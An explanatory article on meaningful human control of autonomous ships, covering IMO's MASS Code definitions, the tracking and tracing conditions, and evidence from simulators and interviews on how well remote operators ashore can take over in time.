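# Meaningful human control and the weighing of risks against benefits in autonomous shipping

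## What are autonomous ships, and what is asked of those who operate them?

An autonomous ship is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This is how the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, defines a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS) in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a set of voluntary rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), only a limited number of ships sail without a crew or under remote control, though successful trials are becoming more common.

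The International Maritime Organization (IMO) counts a vessel as a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) when autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise perform. A ship steered from an office on land is therefore a MASS even if its software never chooses a course, but automatic equipment on the bridge does not by itself make a ship a MASS. The IMO's MASS Code uses the word "autonomous" more narrowly, for equipment that can determine an action without human intervention under specified conditions.

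The Code covers cargo ships but not warships. The literature on the ethics of autonomous vessels also covers passenger ferries, survey boats, naval craft and vehicles that spend weeks under water. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed craft that carries out its mission submerged, often out of radio contact. *Ethics of marine robots* (Larbey, Studley and colleagues, 2021), a review for Britain's National Oceanography Centre, uses the broader term "unmanned underwater vehicle" for any submersible that works without an occupant, including those that a person operates from elsewhere. Some are very simple. The floats of the international Argo programme measure the temperature and salinity of the ocean, and no operator can redirect one after its release; when the battery runs out, the float sinks to the seabed. Underwater gliders carry an altimeter that keeps them off the bottom,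 but most cannot detect more complicated obstacles. A consortium of research institutes and companies is developing a more ambitious vehicle, the Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a modular craft with fuel cells for long missions in places such as the sea beneath Arctic ice.

Underwater craft often need more autonomy than other vessels because communicating through water is difficult (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022, *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*). A cable to a ship restores contact, but it limits how deep the vehicle can go and requires the ship to stay with it. Tärnholm and Liwång therefore base their analysis on missions in which the vehicle operates for three weeks without any human interaction.

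### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

For several years IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees, which it developed while reviewing how far its existing rules could apply to them.

| Degree | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers on board run the ship with automated decision support | Software on a tanker recommends a turn to avoid a fishing boat, and the officer on the bridge makes the turn |
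| Two | People elsewhere operate the ship, with seafarers on board | An operator on land steers a coastal freighter while two sailors aboard stand ready to take the wheel |
| Three | People elsewhere operate the ship, with no crew on board | An operator on land steers an empty barge to its next berth |
| Four | The ship's own systems determine its actions | A small container ship sets its course and speed between two ports and avoids traffic without instructions |

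The 2026 Code's definitions do not include these four degrees, although the shipping news site gCaptain describes the Code as covering them. The definition of a MASS keeps the phrase "to a varying degree", but the Code now classifies ships' operation by "modes of operation". A mode of operation is the condition under which a ship's functions run, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without people on board. IACS (2026), the international association of the societies that survey and classify ships, dates the change in vocabulary to June 2023, when IMO's safety committee agreed on this working term along with several others.

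A degree describes a whole ship, whereas a mode describes how particular functions are being carried out and can change during a voyage. No single degree fits a container ship that navigates by itself on the open ocean, is steered by an operator on land near port, and has an engineer on board looking after the engines throughout. Under the Code, its owner has to describe, for each mode, which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software handles them, who supervises, and where those people are. A ship of the first degree may not need the Code, since IMO applies it only where the government that registers the ship finds the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. Much of the writing on autonomous shipping still uses the degrees as a convenient shorthand.

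### Where the people are

People who operate a ship from elsewhere work in a remote operations centre, which IMO defines as a location, remote from the ship, from which some or all of the ship's functions can be operated. The definition doesn't require the centre to be on land. A remote operator is a qualified person who does this work. Operators at one centre may be responsible for several ships, which can change the job considerably. For example, IMO says that if a centre's operators are approved to control one ship and the company adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

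How closely the operator is involved is a separate matter from where the operator sits. Three terms are in common use:

- A person **in the loop** can intervene in each decision that the system makes.
- A person **on the loop** monitors the system and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval.
- A person **in command** decides only when and how to use the system, which then runs by itself.

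The meaning of "in the loop" varies. Larbey and colleagues describe a person as "in the loop" if they supervise an automated process and give input at key stages. In one of their examples, from research on gliders, software recommends settings before a mission, which a human pilot can assess and change. They describe the human as "out of the loop" when a system performs all its functions without human input. A vehicle can move between these arrangements within one mission. Mesobot, a robot for tracking and studying swimming animals, starts out on a cable that gives it power and lets people on a ship control it, then continues under water without human control.

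In *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of the underwater mothership, including people from marine research, ship safety and offshore energy. The interviewees disagreed about how far control depends on being able to intervene. One described leaving the vehicle submerged while the research ship moved on to another area, out of communication range. This interviewee knew that intervention would then be impossible but still felt in control, because a human had decided to leave the vehicle there. Schmitz and Braun treat this as perceived control, which they distinguish from actual control. Other interviewees wanted to be able to intervene at any moment. One interviewee saw little point in that, since people who insist on constant monitoring and intervention can keep using vehicles with a cable. The sample was small and Schmitz and Braun do not generalise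 from it, but the disagreement matters because autonomous vehicles tend to be most useful where nobody can reach them.

### The operational envelope and the fallback state

Nobody expects an autonomous ship to cope with everything. Its operational envelope states the conditions of sea, traffic, weather and equipment under which it may use a given autonomous function. Take a small ferry without a crew that carries a dozen passengers at a time across a harbour, while an operator watches from a room on the quay. Its envelope might name the two landing stages, a maximum wind speed, a minimum visibility, a limit on traffic and a working data link. It would also record which tasks belong to the software and which to the operator. (As a passenger vessel the ferry lies outside the 2026 Code, but the concepts apply to it just as well.)

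Individual systems on board have their own limits, which IMO calls their operational design domains. If it is too dark for the ferry's cameras to work but its radar still tracks every boat nearby, the cameras have left their domain, while the ferry as a whole may remain within its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ferry can no longer stay within its envelope and has to enter a fallback state.

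A fallback state is the safest condition that a ship can enter by itself when it leaves its operational envelope or loses contact. Designers have to choose it in advance. The ferry could, for instance, hold position with its thrusters, move slowly to the nearest quay or drop an anchor. One fallback state is seldom enough, because the right choice depends on what has gone wrong. A ferry without power cannot hold position, and a ferry that stops in the main channel may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. IMO uses the term "unsafe state" for a ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

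The choice can be even narrower under water. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) in open water can send up a buoy and make contact by satellite, but one of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees could think of no way to do this beneath ice.

### Three demands on one ferry

Writers on autonomous vessels ask three things of the people who build and operate these ships. **Meaningful human control** requires that people keep enough control to shape what the vessel does and for someone to be fairly held responsible for it. The **risk-benefit principle** requires that the risks of operating the vessel not exceed the benefits. **Ethically defensible design** requires that the people responsible for the vessel be able to justify its design both to those who bear its risks and to those who benefit from it.

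A vessel can meet one of these demands and fail another. The harbour ferry might be well controlled, with an excellent operator who watches every crossing on clear screens, understands the software, can stop the boat within seconds and accepts responsibility for it. But if there is a footbridge two hundred metres away and the ferry's route cuts through water full of kayaks, the ferry may well not be worth its risks, because it saves its passengers only a three-minute walk and exposes other people to the chance of a serious collision.

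Suppose the ferry instead crosses a harbour without a bridge, where it saves passengers a forty-minute detour along a dangerous road. Over several years it has fewer accidents than the crewed boat that ran before it. But the company has one operator watching ten ferries. The video arrives late, and by the time an alarm sounds, usually either the software has dealt with the problem or it is too late for the operator to help. The benefits plausibly exceed the risks, yet the operator has hardly any influence on what happens, and it would be hard to justify blaming them if a ferry hit someone.

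Even if the ferry were under good control and its benefits outweighed its risks, questions about its design would remain. Its sensors might detect motorboats reliably and swimmers badly, so that most of the remaining danger falls on people who never ride it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide this. Schmitz and Braun similarly point out, in discussing trust, that an automated system can perform its functions reliably but in an ethically questionable way, for example by collecting users' data without permission for its parent company.

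### Where the demands appear together

The demand for control is the easiest to find in maritime writing. In *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, Mandrioli asks whether meaningful human control applies at sea as a legal principle. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) examine it as a way to make the use of autonomous vessels ethical and safe, and consider it alongside the vessels' promised gains in efficiency and safety.

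Tärnholm and Liwång come closest to stating all three demands in one place. They imagine two AUV missions to a foreign harbour, one to gather information on shipping and one to attack designated ships. For each mission, they examine the technology, the organisation that uses it, and the law and ethics that govern both. Meaningful human control is central to their ethical discussion, and they treat legal and ethical limits as requirements that the vehicle's functions must satisfy. They also weigh benefits against harms, but warn that people tend to compare the worst thing a new system could do with the ordinary, expected risk of a system under human control. In that comparison, almost any possible harm overrides the benefits. Tärnholm and Liwång want worst cases to be one ground for a decision among others, and they recommend operating unarmed vehicles first to learn how reliable the vehicles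 are. Their criticism matters to anyone who accepts the risk-benefit principle, because the result depends heavily on which risks are counted.

The maritime literature has no settled wording for the principle, which sums up several related claims. The official one, in IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, is that the agency aims to balance the benefits of new technologies against concerns that include safety and security. This is a policy statement and does not specify the point at which a ship would fail. Larbey and colleagues describe the goal of ethical marine research as the greatest benefit to science, society and the environment with a minimal negative footprint on the sea. This is close to the principle but not the same, because a project that does as little harm as it can may still do more harm than good. One potential operator of the underwater mothership wanted risks that people can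 assess, manage and keep within acceptable limits, which amounts to a cap on risk whatever the benefit. Movaghar (2023) argues in a doctoral thesis in law that, because autonomous ships could bring large gains in safety, cost and environmental protection, the question is no longer whether to ban them.

The principle adds to these claims a test that a particular vessel can fail, and it makes the operator responsible for showing that the benefits are large enough. Experience in marine science gives a reason for wanting this. Larbey and colleagues report that Marsh and Kenchington reviewed the instructions that journals of marine biology and ecology gave to authors and referees, and found that more than half of the journals had nothing on ethics. Marsh and Kenchington suggested that researchers had discussed ethics so little because they assumed that the benefits of their work outweighed its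 short-term harm.

The 2026 Code uses a different standard, which is the level of safety expected of a conventional crewed ship. This standard does not take the benefits of the voyage into account. The ferry beside the footbridge could be as safe as a crewed ferry on the same route and still not be worth running.

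## When does a human have meaningful control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about armed drones. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons, discusses the mismatch between these statements. The group argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" rules out nothing if setting those parameters counts as control.

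Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee any of this. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats from later that year, gives the hypothetical example of someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. It also describes how commanders keep some control over weapons that choose their own targets. For example, a commander fires a sensor-fused shell at an area, and the shell strikes the first object there that matches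 its programmed heat signature. If the area is small and the time is short, the commander can know what else is there.

This idea of control through limits on space and time also applies to vessels. Article 36 (2016) argued that a larger area and a longer mission mean less control, other things being equal, but that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. Autonomous vessels have the advantage of open water, but their missions can last for weeks.

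The group did not specify how much control is enough. It chose "meaningful" to mark a threshold that governments still had to define, which helped the phrase spread. Governments that disagreed about banning autonomous weapons could all endorse the phrase without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research wrote in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the phrase was appealing because it gave governments and the public a common language, however much or little they knew about the technology. The drawback was that people who used the phrase could mean quite different things by it.

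### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, is the most influential account of what the term means. It draws on the free will debate about how people can be responsible for their actions if those actions, like everything else, have causes. The paper adapts an answer by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person has "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the person's action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

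A process responds to reasons if a strong reason to act differently would lead to a different action in a broad enough range of circumstances. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see from the window that a passer-by needs help and recognise this as a reason to go outside, but stay in because of the phobia. The process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason, so they are not fully responsible for staying indoors. A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those decisions. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin have chosen to rely on the coin, so they can't blame it for the outcome.

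Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's account from a single mind to a person who acts through a machine. They treat the autonomous system as part of how people make and carry out decisions, and turn the account's two requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that P is the statement "there is a kayak ahead" and M is a ferry's detection system. M tracks P if two things are true:

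- If there were no kayak ahead, M would not report one.
- If there were a kayak ahead, M would report it.

Both statements concern what would happen if things were different, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly but turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A ferry that recognised kayaks by their bright hulls would be just as unreliable, and the fault might go unnoticed until the ferry met a grey kayak. The ferry must also do the right thing with what it detects. If people's reasons changed, for instance because the harbour authority wanted boats to keep further away from swimmers, the ferry's behaviour would have to change too. The standard requires only reasonable reliability for the purpose.

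The relevant reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else with a legitimate say, not only to the operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver wants to break them. Similarly, a ship that refuses an order to cut through a crowded anchorage may be under better human control than one that obeys. The theory doesn't specify which reasons count, so two people can accept it and still disagree about a particular ship. It also allows meaningful control to serve bad aims, as when a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to get what they want.

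**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who was unfit to drive at the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier, sober decision to drink.

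The same person has to meet both requirements for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, so the system is not under meaningful human control.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. A ship can track reasons that its designers built into it a year before the voyage, and its behaviour can trace back to a manager who never touches the helm. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars, and a port could similarly close a channel to kayaks while the ferry crosses. The potential operator in Schmitz and Braun's interviews who felt in control of a submerged vehicle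 out of radio range could therefore have been right, depending on whether that person understood how the vehicle would behave if something went wrong and accepted responsibility for leaving it there. Conversely, an officer at the wheel may have very little control if nobody has explained the ship's software to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary but do not claim that together they are enough.

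### What designers should do

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" without knowing whose reasons they are and how the machine is to detect what matters. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a team of engineers, designers and philosophers also mostly based at Delft, propose four properties that developers can work towards:

- **A moral operating domain.** Developers state where the system ought to operate as well as where it can, and keep it within those limits. A ferry may be able to pass a kayak at three metres, but it should not.
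- **Compatible pictures.** The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, of the surroundings and of each other's limits. The dangerous case is an operator who believes that the software is steering while the software has handed the steering over.
- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control.
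- **Links between actions and people.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know that they are responsible for it. Anyone who investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

The third property amounts to a rule for each person involved, which the team takes from earlier work on human–machine cooperation:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

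Ability includes skill, tools and time. A driver whose car sounds the alarm at the last second has full authority to brake but very little ability to avoid the crash. The rule is useful because companies often give someone the final say on paper and consider the problem of control solved.

The team arrived at the properties by brainstorming from the tracking and tracing conditions and grouping the results. It illustrates them with automated cars and hiring software. The properties are well-argued proposals, but no one has yet shown that ships built to them are easier to control.

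Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looks at the whole organisation around a machine. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. Two are tracking and tracing. A third separates "proximal" control, by those close to the machine's operation, from "distal" control, by designers, regulators and society, who act more slowly and from further away. Under the other principles, designers should consider the system as a whole, including the institutions around it, and apply meaningful control both when they design the system and when they evaluate it in use. They should keep improving it, both through deliberate outside changes and through what operators and software learn from experience. They should also involve a broad range of the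 people concerned, make human and machine roles clear wherever control is shared, and build in redundancy so that one failure does not end in catastrophe. Calvert notes that the theory of meaningful human control had not previously included redundancy.

Calvert places remote supervisors on the boundary between proximal and distal control, but counts them as proximal because they can directly change what the machine does. Someone watching a ship from an office may therefore have a helmsman's powers with a view of events closer to a manager's.

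### The concept at sea

A ship's autonomy depends on how well it can operate without help and how much it is allowed to decide on its own. Both vary with the situation. An operator may have nothing to do for hours on the open sea and then, with little warning, a great deal to do near a port. Someone supervising several ships cannot maintain even a minimal picture of what is happening around all of them. They have to rebuild that picture when a ship needs attention, and the equipment ashore should help them do it quickly. On this view, a shore operator recovers control when it is needed, so the time available to do so is as important as the controls themselves.

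Time is also central to *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025), which draws on accidents and working practice in shipping, aviation and the oil industry. Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. This definition makes control a property of the whole system, so if an operator fails to understand an alarm that nobody could have understood in time, the system lacked meaningful control before the operator acted.

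Johnsen and Park prefer "meaningful human control" to "human oversight", the term in the European Union's AI Act. They say the Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and intervene in them. They argue that meaningful control is a more useful concept because it also covers the design of the technology and the organisation that keep people in control. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because by their own description the Act also sets requirements for design. But they are right that a company could give an operator a screen and a stop button and call this oversight without ever checking whether the operator can use them in time.

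Johnsen and Park estimate roughly how long an operator needs to understand a new situation. A widely used guideline for alarms allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, from which they derive ten minutes for each. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 took about two minutes to decide what to do, but they had long experience and an excellent cockpit. Radar equipment for avoiding collisions at sea needs one to three minutes just to identify a problem. Johnsen and Park conclude that operators should not be blamed, especially if they had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. These figures are much more definite than the word "meaningful", but they are rules of thumb from other kinds of work, and a different operator or display could change them considerably.

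### Six conditions and a fishing boat

These accounts overlap enough to yield one list. People have meaningful control of a vessel to the extent that six conditions hold:

- **Knowledge.** They understand what the vessel can and cannot do, and know enough about the situation it is in.
- **Authority.** They are entitled to make the decision and to override the software.
- **Means.** They have the information, the controls and the connection they need, and the vessel responds to their reasons, either through live commands or through what its designers built in.
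- **Time.** They can understand the situation and act before the outcome is settled.
- **Ability.** They have the skill, the alertness and the spare attention to do what the role requires.
- **Answerability.** They know that others may hold them to account, and records connect the vessel's behaviour to their decisions.

Different people can meet different conditions, and some can do so long before the voyage. But tracing requires at least one person to both understand the system and be answerable for it.

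Suppose a crewless cargo ship is sailing at twelve knots at night, and one operator ashore supervises it and two other ships. The software detects a fishing boat, barely moving, two nautical miles ahead, which the ship would reach in ten minutes. It turns the ship to pass half a mile clear of the boat and puts a notice on the operator's screen. The operator is busy with an engine alarm on another ship and reads the notice six minutes later. The boat is attached to a drift net more than a mile long, and the ship is now heading straight for the net. According to the manufacturer's manual, the software recognises hulls but not fishing gear. The shipping company left this out of its training course.

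Authority is in order, since the company allows the operator to override any of the ships without asking.

The operator has some of the means of control, since the connection, the camera and the override all work. But people want ships to avoid nets as well as boats, and the software does not track that reason, since it would have made the same turn if there had been no net. The operator's display shows a stationary boat with open water beside it. The manufacturer is responsible for this failure.

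By the company's account, the operator lacks the knowledge needed for meaningful control. They don't know about the net, and they have no reason to look for one because nobody has told them that the software can't detect nets.

The operator has four minutes left when they read the notice. In that time they have to switch their attention from an engine to a fishing boat, suspect a net, find it on a dark camera image and choose a new course, and then the ship has to turn. This is within Johnsen and Park's range of three to ten minutes, so an exceptional operator might manage it. The company should not rely on that. It assigned three ships to one person and accepted a system that reports a turn without checking whether anyone has seen the report.

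The operator's ability is harder to judge. They are qualified and awake, and would have had the full ten minutes if they had been supervising only one ship. But they have no attention to spare because the company has also assigned them two other ships. In the terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the operator's authority and the responsibility the company has assigned to them both exceed their ability.

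The remaining question is answerability. The operator accepts responsibility for the ship but does not understand the limitation that matters. The manufacturer's engineers understand it but assume that whoever supervises the ship will watch for nets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and commanders. Tracing fails unless someone at the company both understands the limitation and accepts responsibility for the ship.

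The company could remedy this without a faster operator. If its fleet manager had read the manual, recognised the danger and kept the ship out of waters where people use drift nets, the manager would have had knowledge, authority and plenty of time, and would have been answerable for the route. The operator would have had no more control over a sudden turn than before, but the ship would no longer have depended on that control to avoid nets. If the manager had read the manual and sent the ship through the fishing ground anyway to save half a day, the manager would have had just as much control but used it badly.

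### Does the concept have too many meanings?

Critics doubt that such a broad concept can guide anyone. UNIDIR pointed out early on that people disagreed about whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. They also disagreed about whether control meant that a person makes every critical decision or whether a reliable and predictable design was enough. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the philosopher Scott Robbins examines "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately, and cite him for the point that the concept still has no universally accepted definition. Calvert quotes a complaint by Ekelhof, who studies military decision-making, that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the context in which people have to apply them.

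The variety of purposes is a more serious problem than the variety of definitions. Article 36 wants to preserve human legal judgment over each attack. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, in which no one is responsible for what a system does. Johnsen and Park want to prevent accidents. These aims can conflict for a shipping company. If operators' late interventions cause more collisions than they prevent, removing the override would make the ships safer but leave the operators responsible for less of what the ships do. Hiring a well-informed manager to approve every route might make it clear who is responsible without preventing any accidents. A company told only to ensure "meaningful human control" can choose whichever purpose costs least to serve.

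Article 36 argues that critics of the word "meaningful" miss the point, because any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "effective", would be just as vague until someone specified the control it requires. UNIDIR adds that the laws of war already rely on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. These arguments defend the phrase well as a way to start negotiations. They help a shipyard less, because it has to decide now how many minutes of warning an operator needs and has no long record of practice to consult.

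A better reply is that the phrase stands for a set of conditions, and those conditions provide the guidance. In the fishing boat case, the different purposes called for overlapping changes: software that detects nets, training that covers the software's limits, fewer ships per operator and a manager who answers for the route. Where the purposes conflict, the six conditions at least show what a company would give up. Removing the override, for example, takes authority away from the operator, so someone else needs enough knowledge and time to control the ship through its design and route. This reply works only if whoever demands meaningful control also specifies who should have it, over which decisions and for what purpose. Without those details the critics are right, and a contract or safety rule that only repeats the phrase gives a shipping company almost no guidance.

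## Can an operator ashore keep that control in practice?

An operator ashore can probably keep control of a ship if they have several minutes to react and are watching only that ship. Control becomes doubtful when a problem leaves them only a minute or two, or when they are also responsible for other ships. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, surveys and interviews, because few ships sail without a crew.

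*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025), a doctoral thesis on remote operation, explains why the job is difficult. Operators ashore lack the physical cues they would have on board, so they depend more on the ship's equipment. They also spend most of their time supervising, and have to manage handovers of control between software and people. Lynch's review of earlier research identifies seven factors that affect decisions in human-machine teams: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and situation awareness. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. After a long quiet period, the operator has to rebuild it before they can do anything useful.

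### From the alarm to the turn

A takeover has six steps:

1. The software meets a situation it cannot handle and raises an alarm. If the software has missed the problem, there is no alarm and the operator has to notice it unaided.
2. The operator stops what they are doing and finds the right ship on their screens.
3. They rebuild their situation awareness.
4. They decide what to do, either by accepting a manoeuvre that the software proposes or by planning their own.
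5. They give the command, and the data link carries it to the ship.
6. The ship responds. A heavy ship keeps moving in its old direction for some time after the rudder turns.

A company's procedures can add to the delay. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, describes a procedure in which the software first tries to solve the problem itself within a set period, and the operator consults a group leader before acting. Both precautions are sensible, but they use up time that the operator may need.

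The operator can also make a mistake by taking over when the software was working well. Someone who takes control during an avoidance manoeuvre may undo it.

### A budget of 288 seconds

Suppose two cargo ships are two nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other, each at 12.5 knots. The distance between them shrinks at 25 knots, so they will collide in 2/25 of an hour, or 288 seconds. One ship has no crew, and its software has just failed to plan a safe way past. The other ship should turn too, but the operator ashore can't count on that.

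Rebuilding situation awareness is the hardest step to put a figure on. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Much like a remote operator, a captain called this way has to take over a ship that has been running without them. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. The estimates come from memory and vary widely, with some of up to ten minutes.

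A remote operator does not have to walk to the bridge. If that walk takes about a minute, the captains need roughly two minutes to understand the situation. The budget below allows two minutes for an operator with three ships whose attention has been elsewhere, and 90 seconds for one who has been watching only this ship. The other times are plausible assumptions. The last step assumes that a medium-sized ship has to move a couple of hundred metres sideways. That is enough to avoid a collision, but a careful officer would choose to pass much farther away.

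| Step | Operator with one ship | Operator with three ships |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm reaches the operator | 15 s | 15 s |
| The operator turns to the right ship | 10 s | 45 s |
| The operator rebuilds situation awareness | 90 s | 120 s |
| The operator decides | 20 s | 20 s |
| The command reaches the ship | 5 s | 5 s |
| The ship turns clear | 90 s | 90 s |
| **Total** | **230 s** | **295 s** |
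| **Left from 288 s** | **58 s** | **−7 s** |

The operator with one ship has about a minute to spare. If the software spends 30 seconds trying to solve the problem before it raises the alarm, only about half a minute is left. The operator with three ships is seven seconds late. Seven seconds means little when the figures are this rough, but there is clearly no margin for a slow data link or a moment's hesitation. If another of the three ships has raised an alarm just before, the operator may first need 145 seconds to understand that situation, decide and give a command, and would then be about two and a half minutes late for the second ship.

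Better sensors help more than faster operators. If the software raises the alarm at four nautical miles, the operator has 576 seconds, and even one who deals with another ship first has more than two minutes left. Training could not save as much time, because the operator's own steps take only 120 seconds with one ship and 185 with three. The ships' speed matters just as much. If both were sailing at 25 knots, they would meet 144 seconds after an alarm at two nautical miles, and even an operator with a single ship would act far too late.

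### What people did in simulators

The most detailed measurements come from a simulation of a much smaller and slower vessel, milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised the simulated ferry, half of them licensed navigators and half regular video game players. In each test, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second. The participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to switch to manual control before the collision.

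Some participants supervised one ferry and others supervised three, and the system warned them in only some of the tests. The table shows the share of participants who took over in time.

| Time available | Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 s | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 s | One or three | 100% | 100% |

With a minute available, everyone took over in time. With 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning, nobody did.

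Taking over in time did not guarantee a good result. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still more than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres, from both boats. In the statistical model they built from the data, the chance of an adequate takeover was 20% with 20 seconds available and 69% with 60 seconds, even though the ferry moved at only three knots. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over, and three afterwards.

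Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) appear to report on the same experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They found that 30 minutes of passive monitoring bored people more than five minutes did but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, so the result is weak evidence of how operators would perform in the sixth hour of a quiet night.

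The percentages also need some caution. With 32 participants and eight combinations of conditions, each figure in the table rests on only a few trials. People in an experiment expect something to happen. And a 60-second limit for a canal ferry does not automatically apply to a cargo ship, which may need longer than that just to turn.

Trials on real vessels are at an earlier stage. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on hazard-recognition software, describes a trial in which five participants overrode a small autonomous vessel in a sheltered harbour basin and commented aloud as they used the controls. The researchers ran the trial to improve the interface, and a sample of five people from inside the project cannot show how quickly operators in general take over.

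### How many ships can one person supervise?

The figure of six ships per operator, which recurs in the literature, comes from MUNIN, a European research project on crewless cargo ships. In the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) points out that the project's report does not explain how the figure was tested, and marks the results as inconclusive.

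Zhang and colleagues describe an arrangement for open sea with little traffic, in which one operator oversees six ships and spends about ten minutes of every hour on each. Each ship then goes 50 minutes without a close look, and at 12.5 knots it covers more than ten nautical miles in that time. They add that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one crewless ship effectively.

Arholm directly tested how the number of ships affects operators, using an early control-centre interface at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen participants monitored one, three or six vessels through four simulated scenarios, three of which contained an incident. Those with three or six vessels reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload than those with one. This is consistent with the ferry experiment, but each group had only four or five people, and a better interface might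 have changed the result.

The ferry experiment has a different weakness. Participants with three ferries also had to watch fifteen other boats, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten, so traffic may explain some of the difference between the two groups. This matters to a company because it could put one person in charge of several ships in empty water and still give each ship its own operator near a port.

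Whether an operator can keep control of several ships could depend heavily on traffic. Suppose that each ship on the open ocean needs five minutes of an operator's full attention every ten hours on average, at random times. When one ship raises an alarm, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is about 2% with three ships and 4% with six. Near a port, where each ship might need five minutes every hour, the chance rises to about 16% with three ships and 35% with six. These figures are optimistic because a storm or a failed satellite link can cause trouble on several ships at once.

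No experiment so far supports a fixed limit such as three or six ships per operator. A company would do better to base the limit on how often its ships need help and how long they can wait for it, and to have a second operator ready in case two ships need help at once.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

An operator who approves the software's proposals without judging them is rubber-stamping. The operator still has the authority to refuse, but that authority no longer affects what the ship does. Automation bias is the broader tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the automation does not report.

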